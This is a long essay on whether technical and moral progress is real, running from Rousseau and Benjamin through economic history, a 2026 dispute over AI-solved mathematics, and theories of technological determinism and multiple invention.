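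Popper cared about the answer for political reasons, and he dedicated the book to the victims of the fascist and communist belief in "Inexorable Laws of Historical Destiny". Marcuse (1959) discussed this link between theories of history and violence in *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws*, and objected that Popper's picture of historicism was selective enough to produce the connection with totalitarianism that he wanted to find. Popper's remedy was "piecemeal social engineering", in which a government tackles one problem at a time and corrects its mistakes as they appear. His argument also counts against grand plans for steering technology, since the planners would have to allow for discoveries that nobody has made.

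### Rousseau on knowledge and virtue

Popper left open whether the growth of knowledge does people any good. In 1750, the year of Turgot's address at the Sorbonne, Jean-Jacques Rousseau had denied that it does. The Academy of Dijon had offered a prize for an essay on whether the restoration of the sciences and arts had purified morals. Rousseau's winning essay, *Discourse on the Sciences and the Arts*, argued that it had corrupted them.

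He claims that virtue has fallen as learning has risen, as regularly as the tides follow the moon. Egypt, Greece, Rome, Constantinople and China became learned and then fell to conquerors, while the early Persians, the Scythians, the Germans and above all Sparta stayed simple and strong. He blames polite manners, which give people "the appearance of all the virtues without the possession of any", so that nobody can tell who their friends are until it is too late. He also blames society for rewarding talent over integrity, with a thousand prizes for fine speeches and none for fine actions. Luxury, which he says seldom appears without the arts and sciences, teaches people to get rich at any price. He complains that ancient politicians talked about morals, while modern ones talk about business and money and value a man by what he consumes.

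Rousseau's case that learning causes moral decline is weak as history. Egypt had been a centre of learning for some two thousand years before the Persian king Cambyses conquered it, a long delay between the supposed cause and its effect. Rousseau often treats defeat in war as proof of vice, and he admires Sparta without mentioning the helots, the subject population whose forced labour supported it. He also cannot separate the effects of learning from those of luxury, because by his own account they arrive together. He would need an example of a society that was learned but poor, or rich but ignorant. Near the end of his argument, he praises royal academies for holding scholars to useful work and decent conduct. He takes the need for this remedy as proof that learning does harm, but the decline is not a law if institutions can limit the damage.

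Rousseau does undermine Condorcet's step from knowledge to virtue. One well-informed but vicious society is enough to show that knowledge doesn't always bring virtue, so Rousseau did not need his stronger claim that virtue regularly declines as the arts and sciences advance.

### Catastrophe as the product of progress

In the twentieth century the charge became more serious. Rousseau had described scholars as vain and idle, but later critics had in mind people who used science and administration to kill on a vast scale.

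The German critic Walter Benjamin wrote his theses on history in the spring of 1940, as a refugee in France, a few months before his death. In the ninth thesis (*On the Concept of History & Paralipomena*, 2006), he describes a drawing by Paul Klee of an angel with its wings spread. The angel of history faces the past. Where we see a chain of events, the angel sees one catastrophe that keeps piling up wreckage. He would like to stop and mend what is broken, but the storm from Paradise that "we call progress" has caught his wings and drives him backwards into the future.

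The image keeps the irresistible movement of the old doctrine but removes the benefit. In another thesis Benjamin criticises the German Social Democrats for believing that technology was a current carrying the working class forward. He thought nothing had corrupted that class so much as this belief. The Social Democrats saw "only the progress in mastering nature, not the retrogression of society". They assumed, he writes, that humankind itself progresses as well as its skills and knowledge, that progress has no bounds, and that it is inevitable. He considers each assumption open to attack, but thinks the deeper error is to picture history as movement through empty, uniform time, in which one can simply wait for the right moment. In a note for the theses he revises Marx's comparison of revolutions to locomotives, suggesting that revolutions may instead be the passengers' attempt to pull the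 emergency brake.

Benjamin's picture is not evidence that things get worse, since someone looking at the same past could count the children who lived as well as the wreckage. His claim about the Social Democrats also looks incomplete. The Depression and the bitter split between Social Democrats and Communists also helped Hitler to power, and the Communists believed in historical necessity at least as firmly. His point about the dead is stronger. Even if later generations live well, nothing makes up for the suffering of those who came before. The best reply is that the living can only remember the dead, but can still help those who come next. This is a reason to work for progress, but it does not justify past suffering by what came later, whereas Hegel's account tends to.

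Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, two friends of Benjamin who had escaped to America, tried to explain how reason could lead to disaster. In *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947) they argue that people developed reason to free themselves from their fear of nature. They gained control by treating nature as material to measure and use, then treated other people and finally their own desires the same way. Adorno and Horkheimer's example is Odysseus, who has himself tied to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens safely while his men row with wax in their ears. He controls himself and commands his men, but none of them is free. People can use this kind of reason to find the most efficient means to any goal, but not to judge whether the goal is worth having. On this view, the death camps, with their railway timetables, were a product of enlightenment rather than a relapse into barbarism. Adorno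 later wrote in *Negative Dialectics* (1966) that he could find no line in history from savagery to humane conduct, only one from the slingshot to the megaton bomb.

Jürgen Habermas, who had been Adorno's assistant, objected that Adorno and Horkheimer undermine their own argument by using reason to condemn reason. The habits of measurement that served the camps also produced vaccines and sewers, so they cannot by themselves explain why one state murders people and another vaccinates them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on progress, most present-day defenders of the idea attribute the catastrophes to the dark side of human nature, bad judgement or fragile institutions. That explains the difference between states better, but it still counts against the earlier optimists, who expected knowledge to strengthen institutions.

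#### Von Wright and Gray on progress as a myth

In his 1993 essay "The Myth of Progress", the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright called unending progress a modern myth. Like Russell, he treated growth as a matter of fact and progress as a value judgement. He worried that science and industry had become a system that expands for its own sake, and he saw no guarantee that it suited human beings. He did not conclude that people should stop trying to improve things.

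In *Straw Dogs* (2002) and later books, the English philosopher John Gray accepts that scientific knowledge accumulates, because each generation inherits what the last one found. But he thinks a generation can throw away the ethical and political gains of the one before. His example is torture, which liberal states had come to regard as out of the question and which the United States government authorised after the attacks of September 2001. He argues that new knowledge simply gives people more power to do whatever they already wanted.

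Gray is right that moral gains can be reversed, but that does not make them unreal, just as a patient who may fall ill again has still recovered. Every state has now abolished legal slavery, the last of them in 1981. Forced labour returned on a huge scale in the Nazi and Soviet camps, but those camps later closed. Gray's argument does count against the belief that moral gains last without effort to maintain them.

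### Who sets the standard

These critics judge history by virtue, freedom or the absence of mass murder. Another group asks who chose these standards.

In *The Illusions of Progress* (1908), the French writer Georges Sorel traces the doctrine of progress to the eighteenth century and treats it as the creed of the bourgeoisie, a class he considered degenerate and that needed a justification for ruling. If history moves by itself in the direction the rulers prefer, opposition is pointless. Sorel wanted to replace this passive belief with myths that stir people to act.

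Sorel's account of where the belief in progress came from does not show that the belief is false. The account is also incomplete, because socialists, abolitionists and campaigners for women's votes all appealed to progress against the people in power. Sorel also judges beliefs by the action they inspire, and the reformers' faith in progress does fairly well by that test. His suspicion is most useful when someone with a stake in an outcome claims that it is inevitable. Such a claim may be true, but it needs independent support.

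Postcolonial critics object more specifically that Europeans treated themselves as the standard of progress, as Condorcet's hopes for European settlers and Morgan's ranking of societies both suggest. If all societies climb one ladder and Europe is at the top, conquest can be presented as help. The Egyptian economist Samir Amin made this argument in *Eurocentrism* (1989). The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano added that the story is also wrong about the causes of Europe's rise. Europe's path to modernity depended on the unpaid labour of Native Americans and Africans, their skill in mining and farming, and their silver, potatoes and tomatoes, as well as its own learning. His point also counts against the single-path claim, because not every region can advance by using others.

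In *The End of Progress* (2016), the American philosopher Amy Allen extends the criticism to later members of Adorno's own school, including Habermas, who justify their values by treating modern Europe as the result of a long process of learning. She would keep progress as a duty to improve the human condition but drop it as a description of how Europe reached its present views. She recommends "unlearning", by which she means treating one's moral certainties as products of a particular history and holding them more modestly.

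The usual reply is that the critics also need a moral standard. Calling colonialism an injustice is a moral judgement, and someone who rejects every standard cannot say that abolishing slavery was an improvement. Allen can accept this, since she asks people to be modest about their moral judgements, not to stop making them. But the reply does succeed against anyone who argues that because Europeans abused this standard, no standard is any good.

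### A more modest defence

The philosophers Philip Kitcher, Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell accept much of this criticism but still argue that moral progress is possible, without claiming that history guarantees it.

Kitcher begins with small groups of early humans who had to cooperate to survive. Cooperation broke down when members ignored one another's wishes, which he calls an altruism failure. Groups did better once people could follow a rule to take others into account, even when they did not feel like it. For Kitcher, moral progress means getting better at repairing such failures. When a person or group resents their situation, that is a sign of a problem, and a good solution is one that everybody affected would accept in a fully informed and sympathetic discussion.

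Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), dispute the view that evolution made humans permanently tribal. Early groups fought, but they also traded, intermarried and formed alliances, so selection favoured flexible behaviour over fixed hostility. When people are reasonably safe and comfortable, new norms and better arguments can lead them to extend moral concern to those they had excluded. The main evidence Buchanan and Powell give is the spread of human rights and of moral concern for animals. They also cite the British campaign against slavery, which arose in a country that was becoming richer and more secure and had a free press.

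Popper's argument does not apply to this position, because a claim about what people do when they feel secure is conditional. Kitcher's method of solving one problem after another is close to Popper's own. Benjamin's wreckage and Adorno's bomb also do not refute people who say only that improvement can happen. Gray's objection partly applies to them. Kitcher hopes to make progress "more systematic, more frequent, and more secure", but nobody has shown how to make it secure. On Buchanan and Powell's account, progress could be lost because fear and scarcity would bring back the old hostility. Malthus's problem therefore remains a danger for these writers, even if it is not a law.

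Buchanan, Powell and Kitcher have more trouble with objections to the standard used to judge progress. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, a moral relativist, holds that what is right depends on a culture's values, so a change of values is "moral conversion" and only looks like progress to the converted. He allows that abolishing slavery may have improved well-being or stability, but he does not count these as moral gains. Buchanan and Powell are vulnerable to this objection because their best examples are liberal achievements that they judge by liberal values. Kitcher avoids listing values, but his rule that everyone affected deserves a hearing is itself a value, and a warrior aristocracy would reject it.

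The resentment Kitcher starts from gives him a partial answer. Enslaved people knew that slavery was wrong without a European philosopher telling them, so the complaint came from inside the society that practised it. This answer works less well for people who do not complain because they have learned to accept their position, and not at all for animals.

The modest view also has a drawback. If progress is local and belongs to one group in one respect, nobody can simply add up humanity's gains and losses. The economist Friedrich Hayek, who also thought of progress as open-ended, praised trade for raising material welfare but accepted that it widens inequalities of wealth and status. There may be no common scale for comparing the two effects. Anyone who says that technology benefits people then has to say which people it benefits and in what respect.

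## Technical advance and human benefit

Human life has improved enormously on the most basic measures, survival and extreme poverty, as technology has advanced. Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* puts the global average at 32 years in 1900 and 73 in 2023, and finds that it more than doubled in every region. Two centuries ago, roughly four children in ten died before age five. By 2024 the rate was 37.4 per 1,000 births, about 60 per cent lower than in 1990, according to WHO's *Child mortality (under 5 years)* (2026). *Extreme Poverty*, a World Bank history by Mahler (2026), estimates that around 60 per cent of people lived on less than $3 a day in 1950, at today's prices, and about 10 per cent do now.

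Technology is responsible for much of the increase in life expectancy. In 1975 the American demographer Samuel Preston compared national incomes and life expectancies in the 1930s and the 1960s, and found that people in the 1960s lived years longer at the same level of income. He concluded that rising income explained only 10 to 25 per cent of the worldwide gain. Most of the rest came from advances such as vaccines, antibiotics and insecticides, which reached people who had not become much richer.

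The poverty figures are weaker evidence for the benefit claim, at least for the early decades. Few countries surveyed household incomes in the 1950s, so Mahler fills the gaps with what he calls "strong assumptions" about how national growth reaches the poor. Those estimates therefore depend on assuming some of what a believer in progress would use them to prove. The figures since 1990 draw on many more surveys. The World Bank's *Poverty* page reports that the number of people in extreme poverty fell from around 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026, largely because of growth in East and South Asia.

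Progress against child mortality and extreme poverty has slowed. Since 2015 child mortality has fallen at less than half its earlier rate, and the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) finds the share of people in extreme poverty unchanged since 2019. Mahler expects that share to reach about 15 per cent by 2050 if countries stay on their present paths. Technology kept advancing in those years. Doctors can already prevent or treat most of the pneumonia, diarrhoea and malaria that kill young children, yet a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is nearly 14 times as likely to die before five as one born in Europe or North America. Mahler counts 43 countries that are not on course to reduce extreme poverty to 10 per cent by 2050, and 33 of them suffer from conflict, poor economic management or serious corruption.

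### What farming did to the body

The move to farming, which began in the Middle East more than 10,000 years ago, may be the oldest technical advance that made people worse off. A field of wheat feeds far more people than the same area of wild land. But *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture* (1984), edited by Mark Cohen and George Armelagos, compared skeletons from before and after the change in about twenty regions, and in most of them health seemed to have declined. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, where people took up intensive maize farming around AD 1150, signs of anaemia became about four times as common and signs of infection about three times as common. Estimated life expectancy at birth fell from 26 years to 19.

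In 1992 the anthropologist James Wood and three colleagues questioned how to interpret such bones. A disease takes time to mark a skeleton, so the damage appears in people who survived for years, not in those who died quickly. More damage among farmers could therefore mean that more of them lived through their illnesses. Life expectancy is also uncertain, because a growing population has many children and so buries many, which lowers the average age at death in the cemetery even if nobody's chance of dying has changed.

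Height is a better guide to childhood nutrition, but the first farmers in much of Europe were migrants who may have been shorter for genetic reasons. To account for this, Marciniak and colleagues (2022) compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights predicted from their DNA. Relative to these predictions, early farmers were 3.8 centimetres shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them. A further correction for ancestry reduced the difference to 2.8 centimetres, which could be due to chance. Stock and colleagues (2023) studied over 3,500 skeletons from several parts of the world and found that people in some regions had become shorter before they started farming, and that height in the Levant and China stayed about the same.

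Farming probably harmed health in some places, but probably not everywhere. Nothing in the record suggests that early farmers were healthier than foragers, even though they could produce much more food from their land. The extra food supported a larger population, as Malthus would have expected, so farming could spread without improving the life of a typical farmer.

### Engels' pause

In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) used British wage and price records to calculate that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage, meaning what a wage would buy, rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent. He named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845, just as the period was ending.

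Allen attributes the pause to a shortage of capital. The new techniques could make workers more productive, but only if they had machines to work at and houses in the growing towns. Capital and labour were poor substitutes at the time. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution at about 0.2, which means that if labour became 10 per cent more expensive relative to capital, employers would use only about 2 per cent more capital per worker. Since employers could not easily make do with less capital, its owners earned more. The profit rate rose from about 10 per cent to over 20, and the share of national income going to profits rose from about 20 per cent to over 40. Workers saved almost nothing, so the investment had to come from landlords and from these profits. By the middle of the century there was enough capital for the new techniques, and wages began to rise with output.

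Allen fitted his model only to the division of income in 1770 and 1860, but it still reproduced the timing of the pause in between, which counts in its favour. He gives little weight to bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws (tariffs that kept bread expensive until 1846), which other historians think held real wages down.

Economic historians dispute these figures. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, reworked Allen's method and got a 39 per cent rise in output per worker instead of 46. Estimates of wage growth depend on the series used. Allen's 12 per cent comes from Charles Feinstein, and Allen's own cost-of-living index would make it 18. Gregory Clark's estimate is much higher, and Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages*, fall in between. They point out that most series multiply a day's pay by a guessed number of working days.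 They instead use the pay of workers hired by the year.

| Wage series | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Allen's version of Feinstein | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

In Clark's figures, wages grew faster than output, with no pause. Allen finds Clark's series unconvincing, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the two higher series.

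Crafts has a different objection, which holds even on the low wage figures. Labour's share of national income is the wage divided by output per worker, and both have to be measured in the prices of what workers make, but Allen had only the prices of what workers buy. Suppose a mill sells £200 of yarn and pays £100 in wages. If its output doubles and the price of yarn halves, it still sells £200 of yarn and pays half of that in wages, so the owner has taken nothing from the spinners. But if the price of bread hasn't changed, a spinner who lives mostly on bread is hardly better off. Most of the gain has gone to whoever buys the yarn, and much of Britain's cotton was sold abroad. With this correction, Crafts finds that labour's share rose from 55.8 per cent in 1800 to 60.2 per cent in 1860, where Allen has it falling to 44.4. The share going to profits also rose, but at the expense of landlords.

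Crafts also thinks slow wage growth was a fairly good result for the time. Between 1770 and 1820 the population grew by 1.13 per cent a year, more than twice the rate the older economy could have supported without wages falling. He estimates that population growth this fast would once have cut real wages by about a quarter.

If Crafts is right, the factory owners did not get rich by shrinking labour's share. But Engels's description of the workers' experience still largely holds. In the two lower series, their real wages grew by 0.2 or 0.3 per cent a year for sixty years, too slowly for most people to notice. Wage figures also don't measure conditions in the new towns. The statistician William Farr's tables for 1841 put life expectancy at birth at 45 years in rural Surrey and 26 in Liverpool.

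### Acemoglu and Johnson on shared gains

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson use this history, among other cases, to argue that new technology raises wages only if two conditions are met first.

A technology has to increase the demand for labour if workers are to benefit from it. Employers decide whether to hire by considering what one more worker would add, which can fall even while average output per worker rises. If a hundred people make 1,000 chairs, each makes ten on average. If machines let ten people make the same 1,000 chairs, the average rises to a hundred, but an eleventh worker may add nothing and the other ninety are out of work. Demand for labour rises when a technology also creates new tasks, or makes an industry grow so much that it and its suppliers need more people. Railways did both, since they needed drivers, clerks and signalmen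 as well as a great deal of coal and iron.

Workers also need enough bargaining power to claim part of the gain. The cotton gin, patented in 1794, made cotton growing in the American South much more profitable and raised the demand for labour. The labourers were enslaved, so the planters kept the profit and forced them to work harder.

Britain after 1840 fits the first condition better than the second. By Allen's figures, real wages were already growing by 0.86 per cent a year between 1830 and 1860, when hardly any workers could vote and unions had little legal protection. The shortage of capital he describes explains that recovery without any change in bargaining power. But between 1860 and 1900 wages grew faster than output per worker, and in those decades Parliament legalised unions and gave most working men the vote.

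Crafts had already responded to an earlier version of this argument, by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, writing that economists who wanted a case where labour-saving technology badly reduced labour's share of income "must look elsewhere". The economics writer Noah Smith, reviewing the book in 2024, doubted its proposal to steer invention towards tools that help workers instead of replacing them. It is hard to tell in advance which tools those are. Cash machines seemed certain to replace bank tellers, but they made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of tellers in the United States rose for decades.

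Another reply is that people also gain from technology as customers. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations since 1948, and that most of the rest had gone to consumers through lower prices. This large benefit is easy to miss in a theory about wages. But people need an income to buy things, and most get theirs from work.

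### Solving and understanding in mathematics

A dispute in September 2026 concerned mathematical understanding, a benefit that has little to do with money. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a declaration that one of them, Terence Tao (2026), posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics, but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

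Solving a famous mathematical problem used to be a good proxy for gaining understanding, because a person had to solve it and almost certainly found a new idea in doing so. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the idea until it could go into a textbook. An AI system can produce a solution without anyone having had the idea, and the signatories fear that large numbers of true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground". They do not think this is inevitable, and write that the outcome will depend largely on decisions by the people who control the technology.

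More than 7,200 people had signed the Fields medallists' letter by 16 September, but some prominent mathematicians declined. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis and that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about eleven, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and discovered a rule about sequences of differences, which he later understood far better than if a teacher had shown it to him. But he disagrees that understanding is everyone's goal. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to do so, and he does not want to tell them, or himself, that their temperament is wrong.

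Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a sharper reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. He compares mathematics to finding longitude at sea, which once took great ingenuity and earned large prizes. Satellites now do it for anyone, and nobody misses the old difficulty. The comparison works for people such as engineers, who want a correct answer from mathematics just as a ship's captain wanted the ship's position. It works less well for the signatories, who want to know why a theorem is true. In the same article, the researcher M. Levent Doğan remarks that universities had rewarded the output of papers for decades, so mathematicians were already using a poor proxy before AI became good at producing them.

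AI may yet explain its proofs so well that people understand more mathematics than ever. That would take deliberate effort, whereas in the past nobody could prove a result without some understanding of it.

### The need for people

Similarly, in wages and public health, ordinary people have tended to share in the gains from technology when someone with money or power needed them.

Most often they were needed as workers. The World Bank observes that nearly all poor households have a single productive asset, human capital, which in practice means their ability to work. It estimates that paying poor workers what comparable non-poor workers earn could cut poverty by nearly half. The capitalists Allen describes also had to pay workers more once they had plenty of machines and needed people to run them.

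The need for soldiers has given governments a reason to improve children's health and to tax the rich. During the Boer War of 1899–1902 the British army rejected so many volunteers as unfit that the government appointed a committee on "physical deterioration". Parliament authorised school meals in 1906 and required medical inspections in schools in 1907. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that states raised taxes on the wealthy most steeply when they fought with mass armies, because it seemed unfair to conscript the poor and leave the rich alone.

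A government that lives on taxes from wages also has a reason to keep its people healthy and employed. Equatorial Guinea's government has had much less reason since it struck oil in the 1990s. Output per head rose to among the highest in Africa, but most of the population stayed poor. Norway shared its oil wealth widely, but Norwegians already had strong unions and the vote when they found oil. Votes can matter a good deal by themselves. The economist Grant Miller (2008) compared American states, which gave women the vote at different dates, and found that soon after women could vote, public health spending rose and child mortality fell by 8 to 15 per cent.

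People gained most from being needed when they could also withhold what others needed from them, by striking, leaving or voting a government out. Planters needed enslaved people and landlords needed peasants, but the enslaved people and peasants gained little from it. If machines could do nearly all the work, a strike would lose most of its force.

Some people have benefited from help given by others who did not need them. In 2003 the United States began paying for HIV treatment in poor countries, mostly in Africa, and the programme is credited with saving about 25 million lives. The patients did not work for Americans, pay US taxes or vote in US elections. They gained as much from goodwill as they could have from bargaining power. But when the US government froze and then cut much of its foreign health aid in 2025, the patients had almost no way to make it reconsider.

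## A fixed order of inventions

Acemoglu and Johnson want to steer invention towards tools that help workers, which makes sense only if technology can develop in more than one way. Technological determinists often doubt that it can. Determinism combines two claims, that inventions come in a fixed order and that technology determines the form of society, and they need different evidence. Marx made the second claim in 1847 when he wrote that the hand-mill gives us the feudal lord and the steam-mill the industrial capitalist.

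Writers often treat the two theses as one. Brian Martin, reviewing a 1994 volume of essays on determinism, lists its contributors' definitions. Most mention only the effect of technology on society, but one adds that innovation follows an "inevitable" course. Either thesis could be true without the other. Every society might have to develop the same machines in the same order but still be able to organise itself around them in many ways, as the United States and the Soviet Union ran similar factories under opposite rules of ownership. It is also possible that each machine brings its own kind of society, but that people can choose which machines to build. The claim that technology must follow a single path depends only on the thesis about order.

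### Heilbroner's argument

The American economist Robert Heilbroner, in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), argued that technology follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". He thought a society must have the hand-mill before the steam-mill, the steam-mill before the hydroelectric plant, and electricity before nuclear power. He knew of no empirical studies of the question and offered what he called suggestive evidence.

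Inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that they are working along a shared frontier of knowledge rather than picking ideas at random. Related inventions also arrive in clusters. Heilbroner quotes an example from the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who had counted 21 basically different means of flying and 20 or 30 ways to control birth. This variety fits badly with a single path of invention. Such clusters suggest that conditions determine roughly when people solve a problem, but leave open how they solve it.

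Heilbroner also thought that technology makes no leaps, since nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to get power from the atom in 1700. He thought it was predictable in outline, so that many scientists would risk a general forecast 25 or even 50 years ahead. In the year he wrote, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright reviewed the list in 2002 and found that fewer than half had appeared by then, though about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications had. Their forecasts were better than guesses, but are weak support for a fixed sequence outside computing.

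Heilbroner gave two deeper reasons for expecting an order. Inventors can use only what people already know, and they can build only what the workshops of their time can make. A steam engine requires both some knowledge of how steam expands and the ability to cast large iron cylinders with fair accuracy. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam-driven device in the first century AD, but it remained a toy. Seventeen centuries later, James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to fit a piston to a cylinder. Other industries must also be able to adapt to a new machine, which requires specialised firms and a large stock of capital.

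These constraints explain why an invention cannot come early, but not why it has to come soon afterwards, or at all. Heilbroner himself remarks that the hand-mill was well behind the best technical knowledge of the Middle Ages, so something other than knowledge was holding millers back. His sequence also looks less strict than he makes it. A hydroelectric plant needs a turbine and a generator, neither of which contains a steam engine. Benoît Fourneyron built a successful water turbine in 1827 and Michael Faraday a simple generator in 1831, when many factories still ran on water power. Steam helped to build the industry that later made such machines in quantity, but a country with fast rivers and no coal might have reached electricity by a different route.

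Heilbroner warned that the order in which machines appeared does not prove that they had to appear in that order. He also accepted that some societies put little effort into invention, and that rewards influence where technology advances. For example, interchangeable parts appeared in France and then independently in England, but did not catch on in either country because there was no demand from the government or the market. They succeeded in America, where the government paid for them and labour was expensive.

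He ended by treating technological determinism as a problem of one historical period, "high capitalism and low socialism", in which technical change is fast and the means of controlling it are still crude. In a later essay, which *No True Scotland* quotes, he wrote that capitalism has an "economic force field" that guides how people apply inventions, so he thought one could say much more about the path of technology in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China. This makes the thesis more believable but also changes it, because if competition for profit keeps technology on its path, the path depends partly on an institution that people made. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, goes further, reporting that historians who study the origins of technologies generally regard them as social products that democracies can control.

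### How often people invent the same thing

When Heilbroner called simultaneous discovery well known in 1967, sociologists had been collecting cases for decades. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 cases in 1922. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions are inevitable once their preconditions are in place and do not depend on any single inventor.

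The sociologist Robert Merton stated the conditions more fully in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). He wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn their attention to the problem. He noted with some amusement that people had been independently rediscovering this idea for centuries. The condition about attention matters because governments, companies and universities influence what investigators work on.

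Merton went further, according to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, and held that all discoveries are in principle multiple, so that those made only once are the exceptions that need explaining. The historian John Hedley Brooke describes one of his arguments. Scientists worry about being first, which suggests that they know somebody else would soon make the same discovery, and that a lone discovery is usually one that others would have made if publication had not stopped them from looking. Merton's best example is the chemist Henry Cavendish, who left many results unpublished, so others kept looking and found the same things. As a general rule, though, the claim cannot be disproved, because shared discoveries count as evidence for it and any lone discovery can be explained as one that was published before others could make it.

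The historian of science Derek de Solla Price pointed out in 1963 that chance alone would also produce many duplicates. If a thousand blindfolded people each reach for one of a thousand apples, the probability that exactly *k* hands land on a particular apple is about 1/(*e* × *k*!), where *e* is about 2.718. About 264 apples therefore get two or more hands, 368 get one, and 368 get none. Price found that the numbers of double, triple and quadruple discoveries on Merton's list were close to this pattern. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, describes similar work by the psychologist Dean Simonton on 1,546 cases and takes it as evidence that inventors are interchangeable. They may be, but in the same model more than a third of the apples are left, at least until people reach again. This share can't be checked against history, because nobody can list the inventions that were never made.

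#### From lists to rates

A list of examples shows that duplication happens but not how often. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, reviews studies that start from a whole population of papers or patents. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 63 per cent said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2 per cent said it had happened on their current project. Clancy assumes that these projects were on average half finished, and estimates the chance of being beaten over a whole project at about 2.5 per cent. Another study used a database in which biologists deposit protein structures before they publish. The deposits show when two teams were working on the same structure.

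| What the researchers counted | Share with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| Scientific projects, 1966 survey | about 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| US patents involved in disputes over who invented first | 0.02% |
| US patents that someone reinvented within a later decade | at most about 8% |
| Major inventions, 1800–1970, with several successes or near-successes | 38% |

The low rates suggest that for most ideas, nobody else is ready to step in if the inventor gives up. If an inventor drops an idea, and each year there is a 2 to 3 per cent chance that somebody else publishes it, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is 54 to 67 per cent (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). Clancy is cautious about this calculation because it assumes that the yearly chance stays the same and that all ideas are alike, whereas promising proteins attract far more teams than obscure ones. If an important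 idea has a 10 per cent chance of being found each year, the chance that nobody finds it within twenty years falls to 12 per cent.

The last row of the table comes from Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, which examines about 190 inventions from a Wikipedia list of those with a profound and lasting effect. Potter found some kind of parallel effort in 105 cases, and in 72 of those several people succeeded or nearly did. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another. Potter tried to leave out copying, such as Thomas Hancock's method of vulcanising rubber, which Hancock worked out only after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's. He did count ideas that were only described if the mechanism could plausibly have worked, such as the transistor that Julius Lilienfeld patented in 1926 and probably never built.

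The gap between 3 and 38 per cent probably reflects differences in importance, as both Clancy and Potter suggest. But Potter's list is limited, as Price's apples illustrate, because it contains only things that somebody did invent. It is good evidence that the world would have had the light bulb without Edison, but it provides little evidence about what people could have invented but didn't.

Periods when scientists could not read one another's work come closer to an experiment. Clancy cites a study of the First World War, when the share of citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent. The titles of papers from the two sides became less alike with every year of fighting. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialities. Persi Diaconis of Harvard was stuck on a problem for twenty years until a Soviet mathematician introduced him to a large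 body of Soviet work on similar problems. In both cases the two sides had started with much the same science, and a few years or decades apart were enough for them to diverge.

In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy accepts much of the claim that technologies are inevitable but rejects the idea that they must arrive in a fixed order. He suggests that if history ran again, the major kinds of technology would probably appear eventually, but their timing, sequence and details could differ a great deal, partly because a technology with an early lead tends to extend it.

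### "Discovered, not forged"

Barnett and colleagues defend the stronger view. They describe technology as a tech tree, in which each invention depends on earlier ones, and argue that people discover this tree rather than design it. Nobody could make a telescope, for example, before learning to grind lenses. They add that inventions come soon after they become possible, and that isolated societies develop the same ones.

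Their best case of simultaneous invention is aluminium smelting. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that the industry still uses, which dissolves aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passes an electric current through it. Because both men arrived at the same method as well as the same product, the case supports the idea that there is often one efficient solution. But it does not show that any civilisation would have found that solution, since Hall and Héroult had learned the same European chemistry and dynamos had recently made large currents affordable in both countries.

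The telephone is weaker evidence. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application on 14 February 1876, and on the same day Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a notice of an invention still in progress. Historians have long argued over whether Bell learned what Gray's filing contained, because the liquid transmitter Bell used to send his first intelligible speech a few weeks later resembled the one Gray had described.

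Societies that had no contact make a better test, since they could not draw on the same knowledge. Barnett and colleagues point out that the peoples of the Americas had been developing separately for over 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519. Yet the Aztecs, like the Spanish, had irrigation and terraced fields, street grids around central plazas, dyed cotton, currency, monumental stone buildings, a hereditary nobility and tax collectors. Barnett and colleagues compare these similarities to those between the eyes of vertebrates and octopuses, which evolved separately but both have a lens, an iris and a retina.

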